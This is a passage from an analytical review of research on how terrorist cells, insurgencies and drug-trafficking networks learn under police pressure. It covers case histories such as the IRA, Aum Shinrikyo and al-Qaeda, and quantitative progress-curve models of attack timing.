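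The cells that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 and London's transport system in 2005 already had local knowledge. The London bombers had grown up in Britain, and two of them had also trained in Pakistan. Most of the Madrid group had lived in Spain for years. Some had trafficked drugs, and their contacts led the group to a former miner who could get explosives. Trafficking had also given them practice in dealing with criminals and avoiding the police, which they had little chance to get while preparing the attack.

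In 2007 a group that included medical doctors tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. Kenney contrasts them with the less educated London bombers of 2005, whose attack left 56 people dead, including the four bombers. Local knowledge can't explain the whole difference, because at least one of the doctors lived and worked in Britain. The 2007 plotters lacked skill with bombs, and their education did not make up for it. Nobody is sure how the 2005 bombers got their skill. According to the official British account, it was more likely that someone with experience had advised them than that they had relied on published sources alone.

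### Careless and still deadly

Even the militants who succeeded made basic mistakes. Kenney found that members of various plots got traffic fines, behaved suspiciously when police questioned them, or traveled together when they should have stayed apart. A Spanish civil guard later testified that he had fined Jamal Ahmidan, one of the Madrid plotters, while Ahmidan was driving back from northern Spain with the explosives. In an interview summarized in the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), Kenney spoke of "sheer sloppiness" and said that militants learn from their mistakes only to a limited extent.

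The traffic fine also reflects badly on the police, because the officer had one of the plotters and the explosives in front of him and the attack still went ahead. A group that learns poorly can therefore still kill many people if it needs only one success and nobody follows up its mistakes.

Suicide attacks make it harder for terrorist groups to learn from experience. The bomber finds out whether the timing worked, whether his behavior drew attention and whether the route was a good one, but he dies before he can tell anyone. Planners and trainers can still gain technical knowledge (techne) from news reports and trials, but they learn very little about what it was like to carry out the attack.

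The Madrid bombers survived their attack on the trains, but they carried it out so carelessly that investigators soon tracked them down, Kenney explains in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008). This prevented further attacks and left the bombers little chance to teach anyone else. Kenney found that cells had trouble learning even when they weren't compartmentalized. Novices in compartmentalized plots seldom met experienced people, while in other plots the same few people chose the targets, built the bombs and carried out the attack, so nobody had a chance to specialize.

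### A banned network that practiced in public

Kenney later studied a British group that did adapt. Al-Muhajiroun campaigns for an Islamic state, and the British government has banned it and several successors with other names. *Structure and Performance in a Violent Extremist Network* (2017), which Kenney wrote with two colleagues, uses interviews, field notes and news reports to map the network in three periods. The network first centered on a charismatic leader and later consisted of local clusters of activists with several links between them. The police could then break up one cluster without cutting the others off from each other. The paper attributes the group's survival under growing pressure partly to this structure.

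The leader, Omar Bakri Mohammed, left Britain in 2005 and the government barred him from returning. So, like Colombia's middle managers, the activists had to manage without their leader, whether or not they had learned anything.

*A Community of True Believers* (Kenney, 2020) describes how newcomers to the network learned by joining study circles, spending time with experienced members, preaching at street stalls and going to demonstrations. The more they did, the better they became at it and the more committed they felt. But the community was so closed and dogmatic that it had trouble trying anything new or attracting more people. Like the strict socialization in March's simulation, this closedness preserved what members already knew and made new ideas rare.

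Al-Muhajiroun's activists could get this much practice because they did most of it in public. The network's leaders told followers not to attack civilians in Britain, although some people who passed through it later did. An activist who preaches badly on Saturday can try again the following week, but a bomb-making cell can't, so the network's success is weak evidence of how well secret violent groups learn.

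### One author, two verdicts

Kenney came to regard traffickers as capable learners and Islamist militants as poor ones, although both hide, rely on personal ties and keep their cells apart. Much of the difference comes from repetition, since smugglers get practice in the ordinary course of business. A ring that sends 40 shipments a year and loses one in ten has 36 successes and four failures to compare, and the successes pay for the failures. A cell planning a single attack has no earlier attempt of its own to learn from, and afterwards its members are likely to be dead, in prison or on the run.

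Smugglers get clearer results than militants, because a shipment either arrives or doesn't, and a ring that keeps losing shipments runs out of money. Militants who value martyrdom may count a badly run attack as a success, and Kenney thinks their devotion to the cause keeps them from seeing ways to improve. Traffickers can also hire outsiders with the skills they need, as the Cali traffickers did with heroin refiners, while militants mostly have to rely on fellow believers.

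Some of the difference comes from how Kenney made the comparison. He judged traffickers largely by whether the Colombian trade survived over decades, and militants largely by how individual cells behaved before and after an attack. Medellín and Cali would look much less impressive by the second standard, since the police eventually destroyed both organizations. The difference matters for policy now that the United States has put some traffickers on the same terrorist list as al-Qaeda, because methods that work against cells with no time to practice may not work against traffickers who practice every week.

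The interviews also have limits. Traffickers who talk to researchers have usually retired or been caught, while those still succeeding have good reason to keep quiet. Officials know most about the cases they solved, and an agency that wants a bigger budget has some incentive to portray its enemy as clever. In his research on militants, Kenney tried to correct for the opposite bias. Foiled plots get a lot of press coverage, which makes militants look more incompetent than they are, so he also studied successful attacks. He kept his interviewees anonymous, and he acknowledges that this prevents others from checking what they told him.

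Speed is also hard to judge from interviews because people looking back on years of trial and error tend to remember a problem followed by a solution and leave out the months in between. Mermelstein's story gives an approximate date for the Tampa loss, but not for the first successful airdrop or for when US agents worked out what was happening. Kenney's interviews can establish that one side changed its methods after the other did, but his informants seldom said when each side noticed the change and when it responded, which he would have needed to know to compare response times.

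## Case histories of groups under pressure

Case histories follow one group through a series of attacks, arrests and lost shipments, and sometimes give the dates that Kenney's informants left out.

### Five groups with a reputation for innovation

The five groups in *Aptitude for Destruction* have little in common. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that tried to make chemical and biological weapons. Hizballah is a Lebanese political movement and armed group that Iran and Syria supported. Jemaah Islamiyah was a Southeast Asian Islamist group with ties to al-Qaeda. The Provisional IRA fought for decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The radical environmentalists were a loose movement that committed arson and vandalism, using names such as the Earth Liberation Front. RAND left out al-Qaeda because it was changing so fast that it would have drawn attention away from the others.

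*Aptitude for Destruction Volume II* (Jackson, Baker and colleagues, 2005) presents five case histories at length. Each researcher studied one group and covered the same topics: why the group wanted to learn, what it tried to learn, what came of it and, where possible, how it learned. They read published work and interviewed academics, police and intelligence officers who knew the group.

RAND identified eight factors that affect how well a group learns: its structure, communications, culture and surroundings, how stable its membership is, what it already knows, whom it can learn from, and how much it spends on learning. It did not try to say how much each one matters.

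The study covers five groups with a reputation for innovation and examines no poor learners in detail. A footnote names a few, such as Bolivia's Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army, which had about 100 members and did not survive the capture of its leaders. Without such groups for comparison, the study can't show that the eight traits separate good learners from bad ones. It is more useful for comparing what each of the five did well with what it did badly.

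### The IRA's mortars

Early in its campaign the IRA found that British bases and police stations had become too well protected for the weapons it had, so it decided to build mortars, reportedly with help from military reference books. Shells from the first mortars flew far off course and hit homes and schools. Many did not explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the crew. The IRA's engineers watched what went wrong and changed the design. Later mortars had timers and were mounted in vehicles, so the attackers could leave long before the mortars fired.

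In November 1984 the IRA attacked a base with a single mortar tube. One historian of the group thinks this was a rehearsal. Three months later the IRA fired nine shells at the police station in Newry and killed nine officers. In 1991 it fired mortars at the British prime minister's residence while the cabinet was meeting. The closest shell landed in the garden, so the ministers survived partly by luck.

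The IRA combined specialists with a good deal of local freedom. It had an engineering department and a training program, but its ruling council did not fully control the cells, which tried ideas as odd as sinking coal ships and bombing from the air. When an experiment went badly, the leaders were more likely to justify it than to punish anyone. This comes close to the best combination in March's simulation, in which the organization's code learns quickly while its members are slow to give up their own ideas. But the same freedom let some cells carry out attacks while the leadership was trying to negotiate.

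The IRA kept some of its knowledge after arrests and lost some. It continued to bring out better mortars in the five years after Gabriel Cleary, its director of engineering, went to prison in 1987. But when the authorities arrested an American engineer who was developing an anti-aircraft missile for the group, it lost his early results. This was probably because several people knew how to make the mortars, while only one man knew about the missile.

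The IRA's South Armagh unit made fewer mistakes and suffered fewer arrests than the IRA's other units. RAND attributes its skill largely to its members having worked together for years. The cause could also run the other way, because a unit that avoids arrest keeps its members. South Armagh's location on the border with the Irish Republic must also have helped.

Bomb-making gives some idea of how fast the IRA improved. Early on, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did, but it later lost far fewer members per bombing. RAND credits better designs, including a standard timing unit with safety features. The deaths of the most careless bomb-makers may also have reduced later losses.

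Each time the British found a way to stop remotely detonated bombs from going off, the IRA looked for a way around it. RAND describes several rounds of this contest but doesn't date the individual moves, so its account doesn't show which side adapted faster.

### Aum's money

Aum had far more money than most terrorist groups. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, it had about 50,000 members, more than $1 billion in assets and a secret plant where chemists made nerve agents. Yet its attempts to make biological weapons failed. The cult collected plenty of scientific literature but lacked people with practical experience. Despite its extensive contacts in Russia, it does not seem to have looked for weapons scientists there.

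For a 2011 study by CNAS, a Washington research institute, Richard Danzig and his team interviewed former members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. They learned that one man had fallen into a vat of botulinum toxin and nearly drowned. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain.

In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult. Its persistence succeeded in chemistry, and it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people in all. CNAS points out that the equipment and materials for sarin were easy to buy. Aum therefore learned less successfully in biology than in chemistry, although both efforts had the same leader and money.

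Feedback may explain part of the contrast with the IRA. The makers of a mortar shell that lands in the wrong street know roughly what went wrong, whereas a release of bacteria that makes nobody ill could have failed at any stage of the process. The IRA also carried out many more attacks, which gave it more chances to notice mistakes. A small circle around Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, did the cult's research, so few people could question it.

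The Japanese authorities also learned slowly and had barely started looking into the cult, so it could stay ahead of them without learning quickly. Neighbors had complained to environmental agencies about strange smells from the cult's buildings, but nobody recognized what the smells meant. Nine months passed between the two sarin attacks, and the police did not raid Aum's main compound until two days after the second.

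### Help from outside

Hizballah's record shows how hard it is to separate a group's own learning from its sponsors' support. When its enemies jammed its radio detonators, it could get better ones from its sponsors, while the IRA had to work out its own solution. But Hizballah had to learn some things itself. Its sponsors gave it anti-tank missiles and taught its fighters to fire them from open ground, as a regular army might. Small units that did this were easy targets for a counterattack, so Hizballah worked out how to fire from concealed positions.

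Jemaah Islamiyah learned about explosives from al-Qaeda. On Christmas Eve 2000 it planted 38 bombs, and almost half did not go off. It reviewed its operations afterwards, and its bombs became much more reliable. In October 2002 members of the group killed 202 people in Bali.

The environmentalists had no sponsors and hardly any organization, but they adapted when the solution was simple. Some drove metal spikes into trees to make logging dangerous. When loggers began using metal detectors, the activists switched to spikes made of other materials. Anyone could read about this change in a manual. Activists who didn't know each other would have found it much harder to pass on the kind of skill the IRA's engineers had.

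### Two years of seized drugs

In the mid-1990s, Montreal police took an unusual approach to a ring that imported hashish and cocaine. For two years they seized its shipments and recorded its telephone calls but left the ring in place until they had enough evidence to bring down all of it. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, used the recordings to trace how contacts among members changed as the pressure grew.

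The ring became less centralized, and different people came to occupy the key positions. But according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, who use the case as evidence that networks learn badly, the members did little to work out why they kept losing drugs. They blamed one another and worried about their reputations. Those who had been involved in a failed shipment took greater risks to make up for it, and eventually the ring collapsed. Morselli and Petit suggest that a criminal network's flexibility, usually seen as a sign of resilience, can make its downfall worse when the police are watching this closely.

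The police had tapped the ring's phones and could listen to its members discuss each loss. The smugglers didn't know about the taps and had little evidence of what had happened, because a seizure without arrests looks much like theft or betrayal by a partner, so they reasonably but wrongly blamed one another.

Better security would not have been easy either. Smugglers need to talk constantly, and Morselli and Petit quote a former trafficker who said, "Any attempt at sophisticated coding quickly leads to disastrous misunderstandings."

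Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones blame the recklessness on the structure of the ring, since people whose standing depends on favors and reputation can't risk failing. They accept that fear of punishment might also make people in a hierarchy reckless, but think a secure position would make them calmer. The Medellín organization's patience with Max Mermelstein after his lost flight offers some support for this view.

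However, a later account, *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug-Importation Network* (Morselli, 2009), found the recorded conversations about profits too ambiguous to show how the members had shared the losses. That makes it hard to tell who had a reason to be reckless and who was desperate for money.

### A problem that everyone could see

The German anarchists of the early 1880s understood their problem much better than the Montreal smugglers did but still couldn't solve it. They smuggled a banned journal, *Freiheit*, from London to readers on the continent. Nobody was in charge of the smuggling, the police kept arresting couriers, and informers for the Berlin police had thoroughly infiltrated the movement.

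Victor Dave, an anarchist in London, proposed that a small commission of trusted people take over the smuggling. Rival leaders on the continent objected that a single distribution center would make the movement more vulnerable. No one had the authority to decide, so nothing changed and the arrests went on.

The anarchists failed to make a decision, which is not one of RAND's four steps of learning. They had the information, and several of them had interpreted it sensibly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones conclude that the network structure prevented the group from learning. That seems right about the deadlock, but the objection to Dave's plan was serious, because if the police had infiltrated the commission, they could have caught every courier at once. The anarchists never tried the plan, so nobody can say whether it would have worked.

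Other groups with the same problem managed to reorganize. In Italy in the 1970s, left-wing militant organizations that let local leaders recruit freely suffered badly from infiltration, and the Red Brigades responded by tightening central control over recruitment. The IRA and Hizballah restructured for similar reasons. All three had leaders who could enforce such a change, although the IRA's reorganization was incomplete because its cells still had to share skills.

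### Al-Qaeda before and after 2001

Al-Qaeda lost its headquarters and much of its central control within a few months, so the group can be compared before and after the loss. Before it, Osama bin Laden led a council and several committees for military matters, finance, religion and publicity. Senior leaders closely supervised the bombings of two US embassies in East Africa in 1998 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue from this that al-Qaeda's most successful operations depended on hierarchy.

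They also list blunders as evidence against networks, but two of these date from before al-Qaeda dispersed. In 1999 a plot against Los Angeles airport shrank to one inexperienced man, Ahmed Ressam, whom US officers caught at the border with explosives in his car. In January 2000 militants in the port of Aden overloaded a boat with explosives, and it began to sink before reaching the destroyer USS The Sullivans. Nine months later al-Qaeda used the same method in the same port against the USS Cole and killed 17 sailors. This quick correction supports the case for hierarchy better than the blunders do.

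Losing Afghanistan changed al-Qaeda's chain of command, but the group also lost its training camps, while police and intelligence services around the world began to pursue it much harder. RAND considers a safe place to experiment one of the main differences between groups that learn well and those that don't. A hierarchy without Afghanistan might therefore have done as badly as the scattered cells did.

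Jones expected more exploration after the dispersal partly because cells would work with other militant groups, borrow their ideas and meet people outside the usual circle of relatives and old friends. Jones's example of this new freedom is Zuhayr al-Thubayti, whom al-Qaeda had rejected for missions abroad because he did poorly in training. He later planned an attack on American ships in the Strait of Gibraltar, and Moroccan authorities arrested him.

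Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones later cited the same man as an example of failure, because he revealed sensitive information after his arrest. He fits both descriptions. Al-Qaeda had become open to more ideas, including those of people it had once carefully kept out.

The evidence since 2006 supports the prediction of weaker exploitation quite well. In 2001 bin Laden knew that his satellite phone was no longer private and used it to mislead the forces hunting him. Three years later British authorities tapped more than 100 phone lines while investigating one group of plotters, so his lesson had not reached the plotters. This example comes from the 2008 article, which Jones co-wrote, but Kenney's interviews about careless militants in Britain and Spain also support the prediction.

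Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones found that nearly all jihadist attacks after 2001 hit easy, nongovernmental targets, and few involved anything technically new. The more inventive plots tended to come from people with closer ties to al-Qaeda's leaders or to an established branch. In 2006 British plotters with al-Qaeda contacts in Pakistan planned to blow up airliners with explosives disguised as soft drinks. In 2009 and 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen hid bombs in a passenger's underwear and in printer cartridges. None of these plots brought down a plane. Scattered attackers did start driving vehicles into crowds, but that takes almost no skill.

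Researchers also disagreed about how far al-Qaeda had dispersed. Marc Sageman thought that it had ceased to exist as an organization that could run operations. Bruce Hoffman replied in 2008 that its leaders were still planning attacks from the Afghan-Pakistani border. If Hoffman was right, the airliner plot is better evidence of what remained of the old hierarchy than of the new network.

Jones seems to have been right that the cells would be less professional, but only partly right that they would be more innovative, since freedom to experiment helps little when people lack the skill to carry out difficult ideas.

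### Groups that nobody studies

Researchers know most about groups that lasted long enough to become famous. The political scientist Miles Kahler points out that failed networks are harder to spot than successful ones. A cell that the police break up after its first meeting may leave only a short court file, and one that gives up may leave no record.

Studying only groups with a reputation for innovation can mislead. Suppose 40 groups let their members experiment freely and tolerate failure, and 60 do not. Experiments are dangerous, so only 4 of the 40 survive for ten years, compared with 12 of the 60 cautious groups. Experimenting has halved a group's chance of survival, from 20 percent to 10 percent. But the four survivors have become very inventive. A researcher looking for innovative groups will find these four, notice that they all tolerated failure, and conclude that tolerating failure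 is good for a group.

RAND praised the IRA's tolerance of failed experiments. It studied the most dangerous groups, which made sense because it wanted to understand them. But police can't learn from that research how many other groups tolerated failed experiments and destroyed themselves.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones also chose famous cases. They reasoned that if networks have the advantages people claim, these should be clearest in prominent networks, so weaknesses in those groups count for more. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks networks are always agile. However, they picked episodes in which the groups did badly, so their examples can't show how often networks fail or whether hierarchies fail less.

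It is better to compare groups that faced the same police at the same time. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite research that did this for West Germany in the 1970s. The left-wing terrorists mostly had a hierarchy and a clear division of labor, and they seldom betrayed one another under interrogation. The police routinely infiltrated the right-wing groups, which were loose and scattered. But the left-wing groups also gathered at universities, where members saw each other constantly, so structure was not the only difference.

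RAND warns that a group's operation may fail because an intelligence service secretly sabotaged it, and outsiders who don't know this will think the group was incompetent. It also warns that better tactics may not bring a group closer to its goals. For example, killing more people in each attack may help one group but ruin another that needs public support.

### The Iraqi insurgency

Al-Qaeda's most important partner after 2001 was the group in Iraq led by the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, which joined it in October 2004. Zarqawi's group was one of many fighting the American forces and the new Iraqi government. Chad Serena's *It Takes More than a Network* (2014) treats the insurgency as an organization and asks why it seemed so successful between 2003 and late 2006 but had nearly collapsed by 2008. He argues that many of the strengths that at first helped it adapt later prevented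 it from doing so.

Iraq's independent insurgent groups could each try their own methods, and the methods that worked spread, most famously the roadside bomb. But the insurgents were bad at learning how to keep their allies, and no one could make the groups agree on a common aim or stop one of them from harming the rest. Al-Qaeda in Iraq killed Sunni tribal leaders and tried to impose its rule on people whose support it needed. From 2006 many of the tribes turned against it, in a movement known as the Awakening.

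The United States was learning too, and it had more money. It sent extra troops to Iraq in 2007, moved many of them out of large bases and into neighborhoods, and paid tens of thousands of Awakening fighters. The insurgency might have survived its own mistakes if the United States had not changed its approach at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two causes by studying only one side.

People who study the Islamic State, the successor to Zarqawi's group, reply that it learned a great deal from the defeat. Around the beginning of 2010 its supporters circulated a strategic plan that examined what had gone wrong and proposed concentrating attacks on Iraqi forces and recruiting tribes, as the Americans had done. Craig Whiteside (2018), in *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy*, traces how the group fought a long campaign against the Awakening, assassinating some tribal leaders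 and winning over others. In June 2014 the group captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

This looks like organizational learning in the full sense, because the group had written its lessons down and kept to much of the plan after American and Iraqi forces killed its two top leaders in April 2010. It did not learn quickly, since about six years passed between its near collapse and its capture of Mosul.

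The group also had a lot of help. American troops left at the end of 2011. The Iraqi government alienated many Sunnis and neglected the Awakening fighters who had been protecting them, and the civil war in Syria gave the group recruits and a place to rebuild. Much of the Iraqi army in Mosul fled. These events would probably have helped the group even if it had learned nothing, though perhaps not enough for it to take a city.

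Serena and his critics may both be right, because they describe different things. The insurgency as a whole did not recover, and many of its groups disappeared or changed sides, but one of them, the Islamic State, survived and learned from the defeat. The enemy would have seemed much more capable to an Iraqi soldier in 2014 than in 2008, partly because the Islamic State had improved and partly because most of its weaker rivals were gone.

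## Counting attacks and bombs

Databases of attacks give exact dates and cover hundreds of groups, including many too small or short-lived for anyone to have written their history. Researchers can use them to ask whether a group's attacks come faster or do more damage as it gains experience, much as an engineer might ask whether a factory builds its hundredth airplane faster than its first. But attacks can also speed up for reasons other than learning, and most of the disagreement in this research is about those reasons.

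### The time between deadly days

A progress curve, or learning curve, shows how the time or cost per unit changes as a producer gains experience. Researchers have drawn such curves for factories, software installers and surgical teams. In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), Johnson, Carran and colleagues drew them for the insurgents fighting the American-led coalitions in Afghanistan and Iraq.

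For each province they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, and measured the intervals between those days. They left out attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day. They then fitted this curve:

Tₙ = T₁ × n⁻ᵇ

T₁ is the first interval, Tₙ is the nth, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. If b is 0, the intervals stay the same. If b is 0.5, the fourth interval is half as long as the first. If b is negative, the intervals lengthen, which is what an army wants.

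Provinces with a long first interval tended to have a high b. Across the Afghan provinces, the best-fitting line was b = 0.91 × log₁₀(T₁) − 1.25. If the first interval in a province is 100 days, b is about 0.57 and the tenth interval is about 27 days. If the first interval is 30 days, b is only about 0.09 and the tenth interval is about 24 days. The second province starts out much more violent, but by the tenth interval insurgents are killing soldiers about equally often in both. By around the thirteenth interval, the formula gives about 24 days for every province.

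Johnson and colleagues used only the first interval to predict the deadly days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah provinces up to several years ahead. The predictions were fairly close, but the real deadly days tended to fall later than predicted as time went on, which the researchers took as a sign that the army was getting better at disrupting the insurgents. When Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) published the work in *Science*, they reported that the early intervals were also a good guide to the later pace of terrorist groups around the world.

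The fitting method may have produced some of this regularity. Each province's curve has to run through the middle of its scattered data, so a curve that happens to start too high must also fall too steeply. Even if the typical interval were the same in every province and never changed, chance variation in the data would make the fitted values of b and log₁₀(T₁) fall roughly along a line. With 20 to 30 intervals per province, the line's slope would be between about 0.8 and 1, and Johnson and colleagues found a slope of 0.91. Coalition deaths in Afghanistan certainly became more frequent, so the shrinking intervals are real, but the neat relationship between provinces is less certain.

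### The Red Queen

Johnson and colleagues call the insurgents the Red Queen and the army a slower Blue King. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place, and biologists use the image for species that have to keep evolving because their enemies do. If the army matched every insurgent advance immediately, neither side would gain. The researchers suggest that the army takes longer, so the insurgents sporadically pull ahead, and that the further ahead they are, the more often they kill soldiers.

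Nobody can observe the insurgents' lead directly, so the researchers modeled it with coin tosses, where heads adds one to the lead and tails subtracts one. After n tosses the size of the lead is typically about √n, or about 10 after 100 tosses. If deadly days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals between them shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so b is 0.5, which is near the middle of the values for real provinces. If the army never responded, the lead would grow with every step and b would be 1, while an almost perfect response would put b close to 0.

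The coin tosses also put the army ahead about half the time. In both countries, only about half of the provinces had enough deadly days for a curve, including 9 of the 18 in Iraq, and Johnson and colleagues think the army stayed ahead in the others. But Afghanistan's quiet provinces were clustered. Almost all the attacks took place in the south and east, where most Pashtuns live, according to *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017), a study of military records of bombs. The Taliban are mainly Pashtun, so the north may have been quiet because few people there wanted to join the insurgency.

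A more basic problem is that the curve can't show that insurgents adapt faster than armies. Johnson and colleagues, who took that idea from earlier work on evolution and security, acknowledge that the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents got ahead through clever tactics or good luck. Two sides that adapt equally well would produce a b of 0.5 in the provinces where the insurgents happened to be lucky.

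In Iraq the intervals began to lengthen around the time of the American surge of 2007. Johnson and colleagues use this to answer the objection that insurgents kill more soldiers simply because there are more soldiers to kill, since the number of troops had just gone up. Their answer is fair, but the Iraqi insurgents still knew how to make bombs. Many of their allies had turned against them, which suggests that the curve depends at least partly on how many people are fighting.

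*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objected that deadly bombs were a tiny and unrepresentative part of the war. The researchers had data on 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, while the coalition's internal records showed at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or that troops had found. For Iraq the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. The study also ignored attacks on Afghan and Iraqi forces, and it left out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting for. The post also criticized the researchers for rejecting rival explanations after doing little more than looking at two charts.

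The number of deadly days depends on armor, medical care and how many soldiers are on patrol, as well as on the insurgents' skill. Skill is also unlikely to be the main reason casualties rose in Afghanistan, because the number of Americans wounded by bombs rose about tenfold in a year. CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010) reports that bombs there wounded 18 American soldiers in September 2008, 179 in September 2009 and 388 in September 2010. During that time, the United States was sending in more troops and the total number of attacks was rising.

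### More cells or faster cells?

In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) offer an explanation that requires no learning. They used records of attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and expert estimates of the size of nearly 400 groups. They first circulated the paper before Johnson and colleagues published theirs, and replied to the Red Queen account in a later version.

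In their model, a group starts with a single cell. An attack brings publicity, which attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan their own attacks in parallel. If each cell always needs 60 days to prepare an attack, the group attacks every 60 days when it has one cell and every 15 days on average when it has four. Someone who saw only the list of attacks might conclude that the group had become four times as efficient.

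This process also produces a progress curve. Suppose each attack brings in enough recruits for one more cell. The group has one cell before its first attack, two after it and ten after the ninth, so the average wait falls from 60 days to 30 and eventually to 6. The nth wait averages 60/n days, so b is 1. Clauset and Gleditsch estimated b from the real attacks and got 1.0, give or take 0.1. The median wait was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. The change was slow in calendar time, since groups that reached their twelfth attack typically took more than four years to get there.

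Larger groups also tended to attack more often, as the model predicts. But the experts estimated only each group's maximum size, to the nearest factor of ten, so nobody can tell whether a group grew before or after its attacks sped up.

The fall in the median wait may also be partly a selection effect. Suppose that 80 groups attack every 150 days and disappear after five attacks, while 20 groups attack every 20 days and keep going. The median wait is then 150 days between the first five attacks and 20 days after that, even though no group has sped up. In the real data, only 23 percent of groups carried out more than ten attacks, so the later figures come from an unusually active minority.

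Clauset and Gleditsch think that learning played only a small part, because steady recruitment alone would give a b of about 1 and learning would push it higher. This doesn't follow if recruitment becomes harder over time. If each new attack brings in fewer recruits, growth could contribute 0.7 to b and faster work by the group's cells could contribute the other 0.3, again giving a total of 1. The estimate for religious groups was 1.7, which could reflect more learning, although a group could also reach that figure by moving more of its recruits into violence.

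Their evidence on severity is harder to reconcile with the idea that groups learn. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed an average of 5.1. Across the whole sample, experience was not significantly related to the number of deaths per attack. The experienced groups killed more people in total only because they attacked more often.

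However, not every group wants to kill as many people as possible, and the police were also learning during these years. If a group improved exactly as fast as its targets' defenses, the number of people it killed per attack would not change.

Other researchers can test Clauset and Gleditsch's account, because they can at least estimate a group's size, unlike the insurgents' lead in an abstract race. If growth drives the pace of attacks, a government can slow a group down by making recruitment harder, and it doesn't have to out-invent the group's bomb-makers. Clauset and Gleditsch assume that every attack needs human labor. They expected this to hold even for cyberattacks unless general artificial intelligence advanced, an exception that matters more now than when they wrote.

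### Groups before their first killing

One large study does find signs of learning. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared scientists applying for grants, company founders and terrorist groups. The terrorism data covered 170,350 attacks by 3,178 groups between 1970 and 2017. The study counted an attack as a success if it killed someone and a failure otherwise.

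Groups that eventually killed someone made their failed attempts at shorter and shorter intervals, while groups that never did showed no such trend. The difference was already visible at the second failure. The groups that later succeeded also wounded more people in their second attempt than in their first, while the others did not. Both kinds of group performed about equally well at first, and the unsuccessful ones did not give up sooner. This counts against the idea that the successful groups were more skilled from the beginning, or that they kept trying until they got lucky.

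Yin and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which improvement depends on how many past attempts people draw on. Each attempt has many components, as a grant application has a budget and a summary. For each component, a person either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or makes a new one of random quality. The chance of making a new one falls as the old version's score, x, rises from 0 to 1. It equals (1 − x)ᵅ, where α is a fixed number that describes how readily people reuse good work.

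People keep improving only if k, the number of recent attempts they remember, exceeds 1/α. If α is 0.5, the threshold is two attempts. Someone who remembers only the last attempt keeps losing good versions and soon stops improving. Someone who remembers the last three improves as fast in the long run as someone who remembers everything.

If terrorist groups work in the same way, a group that loses the people who remember its last few attempts could keep failing indefinitely, while a very similar group with a slightly longer memory succeeds. Yin and colleagues didn't measure any group's memory, so this is a guess.

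Growth could also explain the results for terrorist groups. A group that is gaining members will attack more often and is more likely to eventually kill someone. The definition of success also doesn't suit every group. Some saboteurs try not to hurt anyone, and an arsonist who carefully burns down an empty building counts as a failure.

The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Clauset and Gleditsch. Yin and colleagues looked at how groups improved before their first killing, while Clauset and Gleditsch looked at how many people died in deadly attacks over a group's whole history. Groups may learn a good deal at first and then level off.

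### A progress curve without a contest

Neil Johnson, who led the Red Queen study, later helped to show that attacks can become more frequent without two sides competing to adapt. In *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2018), Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson applied the same method to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. The intervals between strikes shrank quickly at first, as they had for the insurgents, and later lengthened again.

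Militants without air defenses could do little to delay the next drone strike, so Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues looked for the cause of the changing pace of strikes on the American side. In their model, each strike adds to the resources for more strikes, such as funding and experience, until limits such as political opposition reverse the process. The pace started to fall after a main drone base closed in 2011.

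The militants adapted to some extent, and seem to have used vehicles less after 2011, when strikes on vehicles had peaked. This would make strikes less deadly but not necessarily less frequent, so it might not show up in a curve of the intervals between them. Such curves mostly reflect the attacker's capacity and are little guide to how well the other side is learning.

### Nine years of bombs in Afghanistan

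*Insurgent Learning* comes closest to a direct measurement, because its data include the bombs that failed. Trebbi and colleagues obtained declassified American military records of 94,679 events between January 2006 and November 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 of these events. Troops or police found and neutralized a planted bomb in 43,420, and found a store of bombs or materials in the other 14,578. About 39 percent of the events ended in an explosion, or about 46 percent excluding the stores.

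Trebbi and colleagues treat each bomb as a contest between the insurgents' attacking capability, A, and the army's defensive capability, D. The chance that the insurgents win is A / (A + D). If A is 2 and D is 3, the chance is 2/5, or 40 percent.

Each side's capability changes from one period to the next:

- the insurgents' next A = α × A + γ × D + new investment
- the army's next D = α × D + ρ × A + new investment

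Here α is the share of its existing capability that a side retains, γ is how much the insurgents learn from the army's capability, and ρ is how much the army learns from the insurgents' capability. New equipment that the army sends into the field protects its soldiers now, but the insurgents can also study it.

Trebbi and colleagues solved the model for two periods. The insurgents' success rate stays the same only if ρ/γ, the army's learning rate divided by the insurgents', equals the square of the ratio of the army's resources to the insurgents'. If the army has ten times the resources, for example, the rate stays the same only if the army learns 100 times as much from each unit of its enemy's capability as the insurgents do. If the army's learning advantage is greater than this, the insurgents' success rate rises over time, because they hold back at first to avoid teaching the army too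 much.

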